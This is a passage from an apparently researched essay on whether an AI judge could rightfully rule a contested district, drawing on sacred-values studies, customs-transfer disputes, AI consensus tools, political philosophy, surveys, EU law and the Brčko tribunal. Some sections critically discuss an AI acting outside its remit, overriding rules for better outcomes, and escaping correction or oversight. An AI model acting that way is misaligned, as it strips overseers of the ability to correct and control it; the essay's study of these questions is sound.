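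In two of the deals, the added benefit was not money but a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of violence from the other side. Absolutists reacted badly to that too. This complicates premise 1 of the case for AI rule, which holds that both sides prefer settled rule to continued conflict. Some people may well prefer peace in general and still be angry when offered it in exchange for giving up a sacred claim.

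Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist refugees, they roughly halved the odds of reporting joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so people do not seem to have softened because they thought the deal had become more practical.

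In interviews in 2006, people close to power on each side wanted an acknowledgement from the other side before dealing with it. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said Israel should apologise for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values* compares leaders' responses with those of the public and suggests ways to reframe such demands.

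An AI judge cannot easily supply those words. In the experiments, the concessions came from the adversary. A judge could draft an apology for North, perhaps a better one than North's own council would write, but if it ordered North to apologise, South would have good reason to doubt that North meant it.

### How strong the evidence is

The deals were hypothetical, and the studies measured opinions and feelings about violence, not violent acts. Most of the tests were one-tailed, so they looked for a change only in the direction the researchers had predicted, which makes it easier to get a significant result. Even so, the main test of whether symbolic concessions reduced settlers' support for violence narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Among students, Ginges and colleagues report that concessions reduced anger but report no matching fall in support for violence.

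*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a follow-up online survey of 1,997 Iranians. Three of the four original researchers took part, so it is not an independent replication. They asked 1,418 of the respondents about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Among the 14% who regarded nuclear energy as a sacred value, the money and the threat both lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected among Iranians. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain the result.

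The other 579 people answered the same questions about nuclear weapons and showed no backfire, even among the 13% who held the weapons programme sacred. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with religion and national sovereignty. But that 13% was only 75 people, compared with 193 in the energy experiment, so the weapons experiment was more likely to miss a real effect. The difference in backfire between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The sample was also unusual, since 83% of the participants were men, more than three quarters had a degree, and over 40% lived outside Iran.

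*Contested Ground* (Manekin, Grossman and Mitts, 2018), by a separate team, supports part of this picture. It used survey experiments to distinguish material from symbolic reasons for wanting the West Bank, and found that a substantial share of Jewish Israelis, including voters for centrist and moderate-right parties, were attached to it for intangible reasons. This limits what an Israeli leader can offer, whichever parties are in the coalition. The study does not show that offering money makes opposition worse, and that claim remains less secure. However, *What Sustains Wars*, a later review in the same line of research as the 2007 study, repeats the warning that buying off committed fighters could backfire.

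The studies agree that people on the same side differ in whether they will trade the same land at all. An AI that estimated South's "price" for the hill by averaging across its residents would produce a number that many of them would find insulting. If the residents who refuse to trade were also the ones with guns, North could learn very little from the average about what South would do.

### The customs money

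Trade seems much better suited to a formula, because money is easy to divide and customs houses aren't sacred. A long-running arrangement between Israel and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, is a useful test of this.

Most goods bound for the West Bank and Gaza come through ports and crossings that Israel controls. Under the Paris Protocol, an economic agreement that Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed in 1994, Israel collects the import taxes on these goods, keeps a 3% fee and transfers the rest to the Palestinian Authority. These transfers, together with the value added tax that Israel passes on under the same agreement, have usually made up well over half of the Authority's revenue.

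Software could handle much of this work. It could match each invoice to a shipment, apply the tax rate, subtract the fee and pay on a fixed date. It could also show both sides, in an open log, how it had calculated every deduction. This might settle many of the Palestinian complaints about the electricity and hospital charges that Israel takes out of the transfers, because these are mostly disagreements about records and sums.

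The destination of the goods is harder to settle. The protocol assigns import taxes by the final destination stated in the import documents. If an Israeli company imports a refrigerator and later sells it to a shop in Ramallah, Israel may keep the import duty even though a Palestinian household ends up paying it. A computer could trace the refrigerator, but the two sides would still need to agree on whether the later sale should affect who gets the duty.

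The fiercest dispute has been over the Authority's payments to Palestinians whom Israel has imprisoned for attacks, and to the families of attackers who died. In 2018 Israel's parliament passed a law requiring the government to withhold an equal amount from the Authority. The government began doing so in 2019 and put the amount at about 500 million shekels a year. Israel says the payments reward terrorism. The Authority has defended them as support for families who have lost a breadwinner, and says Israel has no right to withhold Palestinian money.

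An AI administrator could calculate the deduction exactly, but it would first need to know which law to apply. It would pay the full 97 million if instructed to follow the 1994 protocol as the Authority reads it, but would withhold some if instructed to follow the Israeli statute. The two sides disagree less about the size of the payments to prisoners than about what those payments are, and whoever wrote the instructions would already have decided that question.

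The Authority also seems to have behaved more like the absolutists than like an ordinary bargainer. For months in 2019 it refused the reduced transfers, going without most of its revenue to avoid endorsing a deduction that was a small part of the total. It may have calculated that a crisis would bring foreign pressure on Israel, but a formula designed to maximise each side's income would not have predicted that it would turn down hundreds of millions of shekels a month.

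North and South could write a rule for every tariff in the port and still disagree over how the customs money is spent. If South spent some of its share on pensions for the widows of men who had shelled North's town, North would soon ask why money from its harbour was paying for them.

### Using AI to find agreement

So far the AI has been dividing things between two communities whose values it takes as fixed. It might instead act only as an adviser, helping them find what they already agree on or could agree on if it were worded well.

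The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through reasoned discussion. In the experiments, small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the statement with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it, the system revised it, and the group judged the result.

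More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together. However, the mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and 56% is a modest lead. The disagreements were also between British voters over issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, not between groups at war.

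Bakker later worked on a much harder case. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that brought together Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, recruited the participants. They included Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom the organisers treated as a third group.

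Each group first met separately to discuss its values, hopes and "red lines", meaning conduct that would make further dialogue impossible. One red line for the Israeli Jews was any justification of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The facilitators worried that this would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. They decided that participants could explain its causes but not say that it was morally right.

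All three groups then joined a single dialogue. It worked in four steps:

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously, in their own languages, and voted on some of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they had not cast.
2. An algorithm looked for answers with support in every group.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed those answers into short statements, which local language experts and representatives of each side reviewed.
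4. Participants voted on the statements, and the organisers counted these votes without any AI.

Each statement's main score was its support in the group that liked it least, so a large group could not outvote a small one. The joint dialogue had about 109 Israeli Jews and 29 Palestinians, counting both Palestinian groups together. If 95% of the Israelis and 40% of the Palestinians had backed a statement, its overall support would have been 83%, but its score would have been at most 40%.

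Ten published statements each had at least 84% support in every group. The top demand to world leaders, for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had at least 92%, as did a statement calling for an end to occupation and settlement expansion. A statement that everyone must recognise both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96%. Few people in early 2024 expected this much agreement. The Alliance said that without the process its conversations would have been "smaller and fragmented".

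The participants had already chosen to work for peace, and Konya and colleagues say the results do not represent the wider Israeli and Palestinian publics. Only 71 people took part in the final vote on all the published statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven Palestinian citizens of Israel. In a group of seven, one dissenter lowers support to 86%, so a score above 90% means that all seven agreed. This is encouraging, but seven people are too few to show what a wider group thinks. The organisers have since begun a new round with larger and more representative samples.

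There was no comparison group either, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement came from the AI. Good facilitators with more time might have found the same ten statements. The clearest benefit was speed, because drafting that can take months took a few hours with the language model. Some participants found the live sessions too fast to think in, and one said that people needed to "see each other's faces".

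The design is nevertheless a sensible response to the errors that AI judges make. The organisers assumed that the models would sometimes mistranslate or misrepresent people, so they let participants reject bad statements in a final vote. Participants would have no such chance to reject a bad ruling from a binding judge. It still matters who chooses the questions and the people to invite. Mathen and Sharma warn that powerful actors may use AI tools in peace processes to advance their own interests. In this case both sides reviewed the questions and the results, although the technical team was largely American and British.

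A more basic limit, which Konya and colleagues acknowledge, is that searching for agreement favours bland statements that may be too abstract to form the basis of a peace agreement. People can agree on ending the occupation without agreeing where the border should run, or support an international fund without agreeing who would pay into it. Konya and colleagues suggest measuring how concrete each statement is and rewarding those that are both specific and widely acceptable. They also suggest borrowing the Habermas Machine's cycle of criticism and revision, so that a model could propose compromises that no participant had thought of.

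North and South could try such a process on the river treaty before asking any judge to interpret it. The statement "both communities should share the river fairly in a drought" would probably get more than 90% support on each side, but it doesn't specify how much water each side may draw.

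## Whether better judgment gives a right to rule

An AI judge that never made a mistake might still lack the right to rule, so Premise 5 of the case for AI rule could be false. Suppose two communities, North and South, agree to share a river fairly but need someone to decide how much water each may draw, and an AI judge always gives the right amount. Under Premise 5, the judge would also have the right to bind both communities, and North would do wrong by ignoring a ruling.

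### Raz's defence

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority exists to serve the people under it, and is legitimate if they act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, notes that debates about political authority tend to centre on this view.

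An order should also replace people's own weighing of the reasons. There is a practical case for this, even though it sounds servile. Suppose a question about the sluices has two possible answers, and North's engineer picks the right one 80% of the time while the judge does so 95% of the time. If the engineer obeys only when the two agree, North does what the engineer would have done anyway and is right 80% of the time. To benefit from the judge's greater accuracy, the engineer has to obey rulings that look wrong.

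Authority of this kind varies by subject and by person. A judge that knows the river better than North does gains no authority over North's schools, and a hydrologist who knew the river better than the judge would have less reason to defer to it. If the judge never errs, no hydrologist can know better, so premise 5 looks much stronger if premise 4 is true.

Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself, which is a harder condition for AI rule to meet. Most people would accept that this is true of how much load a bridge can carry, but not of whom to marry. The timber tariff is like the bridge question, but for many residents, whether the district should belong to North or South is more like the choice of whom to marry. The service conception therefore supports a binding AI judge on customs matters better than one that draws the boundary.

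A blunter defence appeals to results, holding that a judge that produces more just outcomes than any rival has the better claim to rule. Its supporters can ask what an objector would say to the family of someone who died in a war the judge would have prevented. Rost points out that this defence needs an independent standard of success and a way to notice failure. North might count the return of its refugees as a success, while South might count the same return as a disaster. If only the judge can say which measure captures justice, its record is good by a standard it chose itself.

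### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to command. A doctor, for example, may know what a patient should eat but has no right to impose that diet.

Supporters can reply that water is different from diet, because when North gets its share wrong, South goes short. This is a good reply, but it shows only that somebody may stop North from taking too much. Even if South's chief engineer knew the river better than anyone in North, few people would conclude that the engineer may give North orders.

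Supporters can find some help in Estlund's own book *Democratic Authority* (2008). In one of its examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund argues that because the passenger would be wrong to refuse, refusing does not cancel the attendant's authority. If a dam above the district were about to burst, and only the AI judge knew which sluices to open, it might have authority over both councils in the same way. That authority would last only as long as the emergency, and it is much harder to show that South would be wrong to refuse a permanent judge of its border.

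American courts have already faced the distinction between advice and command with simpler software. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult it when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but could not let it determine the sentence. Rost reads the decision as implicitly accepting Estlund's point, and thinks the distinction holds because human judges can still form their own view.

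An AI judge that only advises may gain authority without anyone deciding to give it any. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems may acquire "informal authority" because people believe them to be more competent. If an AI teacher tells pupils to hand in their homework, the pupils may come to feel that the instruction itself obliges them. Similarly, an advisory judge that had been right about the river for ten years might come to govern it, though neither council had ever voted for that.

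### Reasons, equality and domination

The American political philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. This requires justifications that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI might fail to provide them. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack access to it or the tools to read it. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret. Or the reasoning may be incomprehensible, meaning that no human mind could follow it even with full access. Engineers and legislators can work on opacity, but that would not make incomprehensible reasoning understandable.

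Supporters can answer that few people read the rulings they live under now, and that what people need is some assurance that the process is sound. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests ways to provide it: published principles about what a system will and will not do, short letters giving plain reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a precedent in American administrative law, where Congress and the courts oversee agencies that know far more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. Courts can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, even when they cannot tell whether it reached the right answer. Caputo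 is writing about delegating the governance of AI, but the two councils could use the same method to check that the judge had considered South's evidence about the port, without deciding for themselves who built it.

This answers much of the objection when the reasoning is merely opaque. Its weak point is that it requires true reasons, and a model's written explanation may not give them. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually give people more insight into an AI's reasons than they have ever had into an official's.

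Thomas Christiano, who writes on democracy, argues for public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. An AI judge has an advantage in meeting this requirement, because anyone can test it by swapping the names of the two sides, and no such test exists for a human judge's conscience. But Christiano uses public equality to justify democratic authority in particular. A vote treats people as equals when they disagree about what is just, while residents who had no say would be equal only in their lack of power. The councils' treaty would give both communities a say in the river rules, but very little say in a boundary that it left to the judge's sense of fairness.

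Philip Pettit's objection is that people are free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone ever does. Someone who can do as they like only because a powerful neighbour is in a good mood is not free, a condition Pettit calls domination. Even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

For Pettit, power is arbitrary when the people under it do not control it, so a supporter cannot answer him by saying that an AI judge bound by rules is consistent. The better reply is that if North's army is twice the size of South's, South already lives at North's discretion, and a judge that restrained North might leave South freer than before. How much freer depends on the treaty. The two councils keep something like the "equally shared control" that Pettit asks for if they can contest rulings, revise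 the rules and end the arrangement, but not if the treaty declares the judge infallible and forbids appeals. The objection therefore applies more to the judge's finality than to its being a machine.

### Rost's six tests

Rost applies these objections to a hypothetical arrangement that the North and South scheme resembles, and calls it "bounded superintelligent authority". In this arrangement, an AI system far more capable than any human institution governs one stated domain under a constitution. Human institutions can dissolve the role and must renew it at set intervals.

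Rost also assumes that the system has good intentions, at least in the sense that it tries to do its job. Rost then considers how such an authority would fare on six tests and illustrates each with a human institution.

| Test | The question | Human comparison | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it meet a defensible standard for rightful authority? | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Structural failure; needs new theory |
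| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it answer and impose consequences? | Central banks | Fails at present; technical progress may help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved; technical progress may help |
| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
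| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' power to challenge European Union (EU) bills | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better design may help |

A structural failure would appear however the system was built, but two of the four failures seem fixable through institutional design. Several AI systems that check one another would remove the single point of failure, and an independent body could decide where the AI's mandate ends.

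Rost describes three ways the mandate might grow, and that second repair would have to withstand all of them. Legislatures, impressed by how well the system does one job, may vote to give it others, and each vote would be democratic. In a crisis, the system may act outside its remit and succeed, after which people approve what it did. Or the remit may be vague to begin with. The councils might ask the AI to manage the river, then the irrigation canals, then the farms that use the canals, without any step looking like giving up self-government.

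Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination are harder because the theories of them fail here. Rawls assumed that citizens could follow a justification offered to them, and Pettit assumed that people could tell when a power was interfering arbitrarily. Both took for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which has always been true until now.

The same assumption keeps the checks on human institutions independent of one another. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, a legislature can still question its governor in public, and a government can appoint a different one when the term ends. Rost argues that with a vastly superior AI, the three checks would weaken together and in effect become one, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves. If they could not understand its reasoning, they could not assess its testimony,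 and so would not know when to impose a sanction.

One could object that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to fail an unelected machine. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions, including unelected ones. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while emergency powers have trouble meeting the test of corrigibility. This shows that an unelected body can do well on the tests, but not that they are the right ones for a district where people are shooting at each other. Failing any one test is enough to condemn a proposal, yet Rost concedes that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. A garrison on the hill above the port would fail nearly every one. An AI judge that also failed several might still be the better choice, which would give the residents a reason to tolerate it without yet giving them a duty to obey it.

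### If the judge is only very good

Much of this depends on the gap between the AI and its overseers. Rost says that if the system's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the legitimacy failure would become a problem that technical progress might solve rather than one that needs new theory. The most original part of the argument does not apply to an AI judge that is somewhat better than the best human judges and whose reasoning a diligent lawyer can follow.

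People might not have to take everything a far more capable judge decides on trust, since they can often check an answer that they could never have found. Suppose the AI works out from ten thousand shipping records that the payroll for a port is a forgery, because the paper came from a mill that opened eight years after the date on it. Nobody in the district could have searched those records by hand, but anyone can look up when the mill opened. Questions of fact often have answers that people can check this way, but the question of how to share a river fairly in a drought does not.

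Several objections apply even if the AI judge is not superhuman. Estlund's applies to anyone who knows better, even slightly. Christiano's concern about having a say applies to human judges too, and democracies deal with it by letting elected people change the law that judges apply. The AI's mandate could grow just as easily, since the councils would only have to find it more convenient than their own officials. If a single system ran the port, the river and the court, all three would still fail if it did.

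It is harder to defend the claim that a judge is infallible than the claim that it is good. If people can check the judge's work well enough to catch its mistakes, they have good grounds for trusting it and do not need to call it infallible. The claim of infallibility matters in the cases they cannot check, where Rost's objections apply in full.

### Whose consent would count

Agreement between the two sides could give an AI judge a right to rule, which its skill cannot. If North and South both choose the judge, its authority rests only on their consent, as in ordinary arbitration. But the two councils may not speak for everyone with a claim to the district. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings described this problem in the 1950s: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people."

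Suppose three groups care about the scheme. The district has 40,000 long-settled residents, and 55% of them favour the AI judge. It also has 20,000 settlers who came from South after the war. They fear that the judge will follow the old land register and return their houses to the previous owners, so only 30% of them favour it. Those owners are among 30,000 refugees now living in North, 80% of whom favour it.

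| Who votes | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-settled residents | 22,000 of 40,000 (55%) | Accepted |
| Everyone now living in the district | 28,000 of 60,000 (47%) | Rejected |
| Long-settled residents and refugees | 46,000 of 70,000 (66%) | Accepted |
| All three groups | 52,000 of 90,000 (58%) | Accepted |

South would insist on a vote of current residents, and could argue that people should have a say in the government they live under. North would insist on including the refugees, and could argue that nobody should gain votes by driving out the voters. Both principles are respectable, but the councils could not ask the AI judge to choose between them, because the vote is supposed to establish the judge's authority.

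A dispute over who could vote stopped a referendum in Western Sahara. Morocco regards the territory as historically its own, while the Polisario Front says the Sahrawi people have a right to independence. Both accepted a plan for a United Nations referendum in 1992. Polisario wanted to rely on a Spanish census of 1974, which had counted about 74,000 people, but Morocco wanted to include many others whose families, it said, came from the territory. United Nations officials interviewed about 198,000 applicants and accepted about 86,000. More than 130,000 appeals followed, and the referendum never took place.

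Separate votes prevent a larger community from outvoting a smaller one. Cyprus held separate votes on a reunification plan in April 2004. About 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan, but it failed because about 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Greek Cypriot politicians still disputed who should be allowed to vote, because many people who had moved from Turkey voted in the north.

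Rost considers fiduciary theory the most favorable to AI government. It does not require a founding vote, which makes it attractive where nobody can agree on the electorate. It treats a government as something like the trustee of a child's inheritance, whom the child does not choose and whose authority comes from a duty to act in the child's interest. But someone must be able to remove a bad trustee, so the councils would still have to decide who could dismiss the judge. Many people in the district would also resent being compared to a child.

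#### What a population can give away

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that all peoples have the right of self-determination and may "freely determine their political status". It does not define "a people" or say whether a people may use the right to hand over part of its government.

Practice suggests that a people may do so, within limits. A 1960 United Nations General Assembly resolution accepts three outcomes for a former colony: independence, free association with another state, or integration into one. In free association, the people remain free to change their status later. The Cook Islands entered free association with New Zealand in 1965 and can still leave. Integration usually has no such exit, but the resolution accepts it if the people choose it freely and knowingly. An AI judge would resemble free association if the district could dismiss it, and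 would be closer to integration if the district never could. Unlike in integration, however, the residents would gain neither citizenship nor a vote over the power they had joined.

Their children would inherit the arrangement. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a man may bind himself by a promise but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in 1789. He calculated from the mortality tables of the day that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after 19 years.

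The usual reply is that people live happily under constitutions older than themselves. This works mostly because they can amend them. A renewal vote, like the one in Rost's definition, gives a new generation at least that much control. It would also weaken the judge somewhat, since a side that expected to lose the next big case could campaign to let the mandate lapse.

A border fixed by treaty, however, can outlast the treaty, as the International Court of Justice held in 1994 in a dispute between Libya and Chad. The parents in North and South could therefore bind their children much more securely to a border the AI had drawn than to the AI, and dismissing the AI would not correct a mistaken border.

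### What people say they would accept

Philosophers usually call a power legitimate if it is rightful, while sociologists call it legitimate if the people under it believe it is rightful. Abiri uses the sociological sense and warns that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a legitimacy crisis, because "performance doesn't guarantee recognition". Social media, for example, gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet many of them came to question why a few companies should make the rules.

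Survey wording strongly affects how willing people seem to be to accept an AI judge. In The Harris Poll's *Judicial System Sentiment* (2023), 43% of 2,002 American adults agreed that they "would prefer an AI judge rather than a human one" if they ever had a court hearing. Respondents had also considered how courts treat different groups, and 79% agreed that courts fail to provide equal justice. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, so the share who truly preferred an AI judge was probably lower.

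When more recent questions offer a choice of roles for AI, far fewer people want it to decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. About a quarter would let it assist with parole decisions. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it.

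YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how much they trust artificial intelligence (AI) to make unbiased decisions. Only 8% answered "a great deal" and 24% "a fair amount", while 27% answered "not much" and 29% "not at all". Most respondents therefore had little or no trust in AI to be unbiased, which is the main thing supporters of AI judges promise.

The Collective Intelligence Project consults people in many countries about AI. In its *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers its 2025 surveys, 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

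A later round covered 1,103 people in 69 countries. CIP asked how they would most like their community to handle its decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them and 8.4% chose a human who does so, while about half wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. CIP then asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many people evidently distinguish, as Estlund does, between having better judgment and having a right to rule.

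At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans are the ones affected, so "we are the ones who make the decision, not the AI". Many of these respondents saw the AI's lack of a stake, which supporters of AI judges treat as a qualification, as a reason to keep it out.

The sample was young, urban and online, and does not represent any country. Attitudes also vary with experience of the existing courts. In the Harris poll, 61% of Black Americans preferred an AI judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study from 2024 in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. The weaker community in a contested region might also favor an AI judge more than the stronger one does, if it expected nothing from its existing judges. This is a guess, because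 none of these surveys asked about a judge between two hostile communities.

### Laws that reserve judging to people

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defends a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable AI becomes. It argues that governing includes having to answer for what one does, and that better output does not change who has to answer. The argument therefore does not rely on AI making mistakes.

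The EU's AI Act comes close to this position for courts. Recital 61, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says AI may support judges but should not replace them, because final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it is not binding on its own.

The binding part of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if a court is to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply law to facts. The same goes for arbitration and similar proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk even in small claims, but one that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload is not. Putting a person in charge does not change the classification. The rules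 for high-risk systems require human involvement, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output. An AI judge whose rulings nobody may question could not meet that requirement, though no article explicitly bans AI judges.

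These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses such as courts, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU's AI Office will not supervise AI in the administration of justice, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so national authorities will.

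Even inside the EU, the Act can apply to only part of a contested region. The Republic of Cyprus, a member state, claims the whole island, but EU law is suspended in the north, where Turkish Cypriot authorities govern a state that only Turkey recognises. An AI court for the island would have to meet the Act's requirements in the south but not in the north.

China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances.

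The rules vary more in private arbitration. French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch law both require an arbitrator to be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company. Under England's Arbitration Act, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends at death, which implies a human but does not strictly require one. The United Nations model law on commercial arbitration, which many countries have copied, refers to arbitrators as persons but does not define the word. The American Arbitration Association avoids the question by having a human make the final decision on its AI arbitrator's drafts.

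Two states that wanted an AI judge could avoid most of these rules. The Hague Convention of 1907 describes international arbitration as the settlement of disputes between states by "judges of their own choice". Its drafters certainly meant human judges, but states may agree on other methods by treaty. But if North and South are communities and not states, their agreement may not count as a treaty. Whether a machine may judge the district's disputes would then depend on the domestic law of the state that governs it, and North and South disagree about which state that is.

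## Whether rulings would be obeyed: lessons from human administrators and tribunals

Suppose the AI judge correctly awards the hill to South while North's garrison is still on it. The garrison will leave only if North's commanders order it to, and they will consider how their voters would react and what might happen to them if they stayed. Premise 6 of the case for AI rule holds that both sides would obey. The best evidence on this comes from human tribunals and administrators, which have a mixed record of being obeyed, even where both sides had promised to comply.

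### Brčko

The closest match to the North and South scheme is Brčko, a river port in north-eastern Bosnia. Bosnia and Herzegovina came out of its 1992–95 war as one state made up of two largely self-governing "entities", the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. At the peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, the two sides could not agree on who should control Brčko, so they left the question to an arbitral tribunal and promised that its decision would be "final and binding". Republika Srpska kept the town in the meantime.

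The Brčko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999) records what each side claimed. The Federation said that Brčko had historically been mostly Bosniak and Croat, that it was the gateway from central Bosnia to Europe, and that Serb forces should not keep a town they had captured and "ethnically cleansed". Republika Srpska said that the Brčko corridor joined its two halves and that the Dayton agreement was meant to give it 49% of the country.

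The tribunal took three years to decide. In 1997 it put the area under an international supervisor, and in 1998 it warned Republika Srpska to start letting people come home. By then about 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, mostly in the homes of people the war had driven out. About 9,000 Bosniaks and Croats applied to return, but very few managed to. After one shopkeeper moved back with his wife and daughter, attackers threw a grenade into his shop and bombed his car, and the police arrested nobody.

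In March 1999 the tribunal ruled that each entity had delegated all its powers in the town to a new district, with its own assembly, courts and police, under the Bosnian state. The whole district would belong to both entities at once, an arrangement called a condominium, but neither would govern it. This allowed the tribunal to tell Republika Srpska that its territory was still in one piece and that its share of the country had grown.

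The supervisor could approve or change the district's laws and give the entities orders. If either entity seriously defied the award, the tribunal could give part or all of the district to the other. The equivalent in North and South's district would be a judge who could give South the whole port if North kept tampering with the water gauges.

A month before the award, Crisis Group's *Brcko* (1999) had warned that giving the town to either side would provoke an extreme reaction. Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska, had reportedly threatened to answer an adverse ruling with force, but no war followed. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Boundary Demarcation*, part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements, scores the boundary provision as fully implemented in 1999, though by then the tribunal had only delivered its verdict. The district's government took office in 2000.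 In 2001 the supervisor imposed a law that put Serb, Croat and Bosniak children in the same schools, which is still unusual in Bosnia. Residents did not elect their own assembly until 2004, so they had little self-government for the first five years after the award.

The supervisor stopped using these powers in 2012, but the office and the tribunal both remain open. In 2025 a Republika Srpska agency bought a derelict casino in the district, which became known as the "Serbian House", and people began to claim that the purchase broke the award. In OHR's *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation* (2026), the supervisor replied that only the tribunal and its presiding arbiter can decide whether anyone has violated the award. A few months later the supervisor called Brčko "a positive example" of compromise, according to OHR's *Supervisor Crishock meets with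 the leadership of Brčko District* (2026). This praise comes from the district's own overseer, but most observers would agree that Brčko has done better than people feared in 1999.

The tribunal had two advantages that North and South might lack. Around 30,000 NATO-led troops were in Bosnia when it ruled, so defiance would have been dangerous. It also had very wide discretion. It wrote that it might well have given the town to the Federation if Republika Srpska had not gained a promising new prime minister, Milorad Dodik, in early 1998. That judgment relied on a guess about one politician's intentions, which the tribunal could not have found in a land register.

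### An outsider who can make laws

On the day of the Brčko award, an international official called the High Representative dismissed Poplašen, the elected president. The Dayton agreement created the High Representative's office to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies, chooses who holds it. At a 1997 meeting in Bonn, the council gave the office the power to impose laws and remove officials, as European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026) explains. An AI administrator set over two elected councils would be in a similar position.

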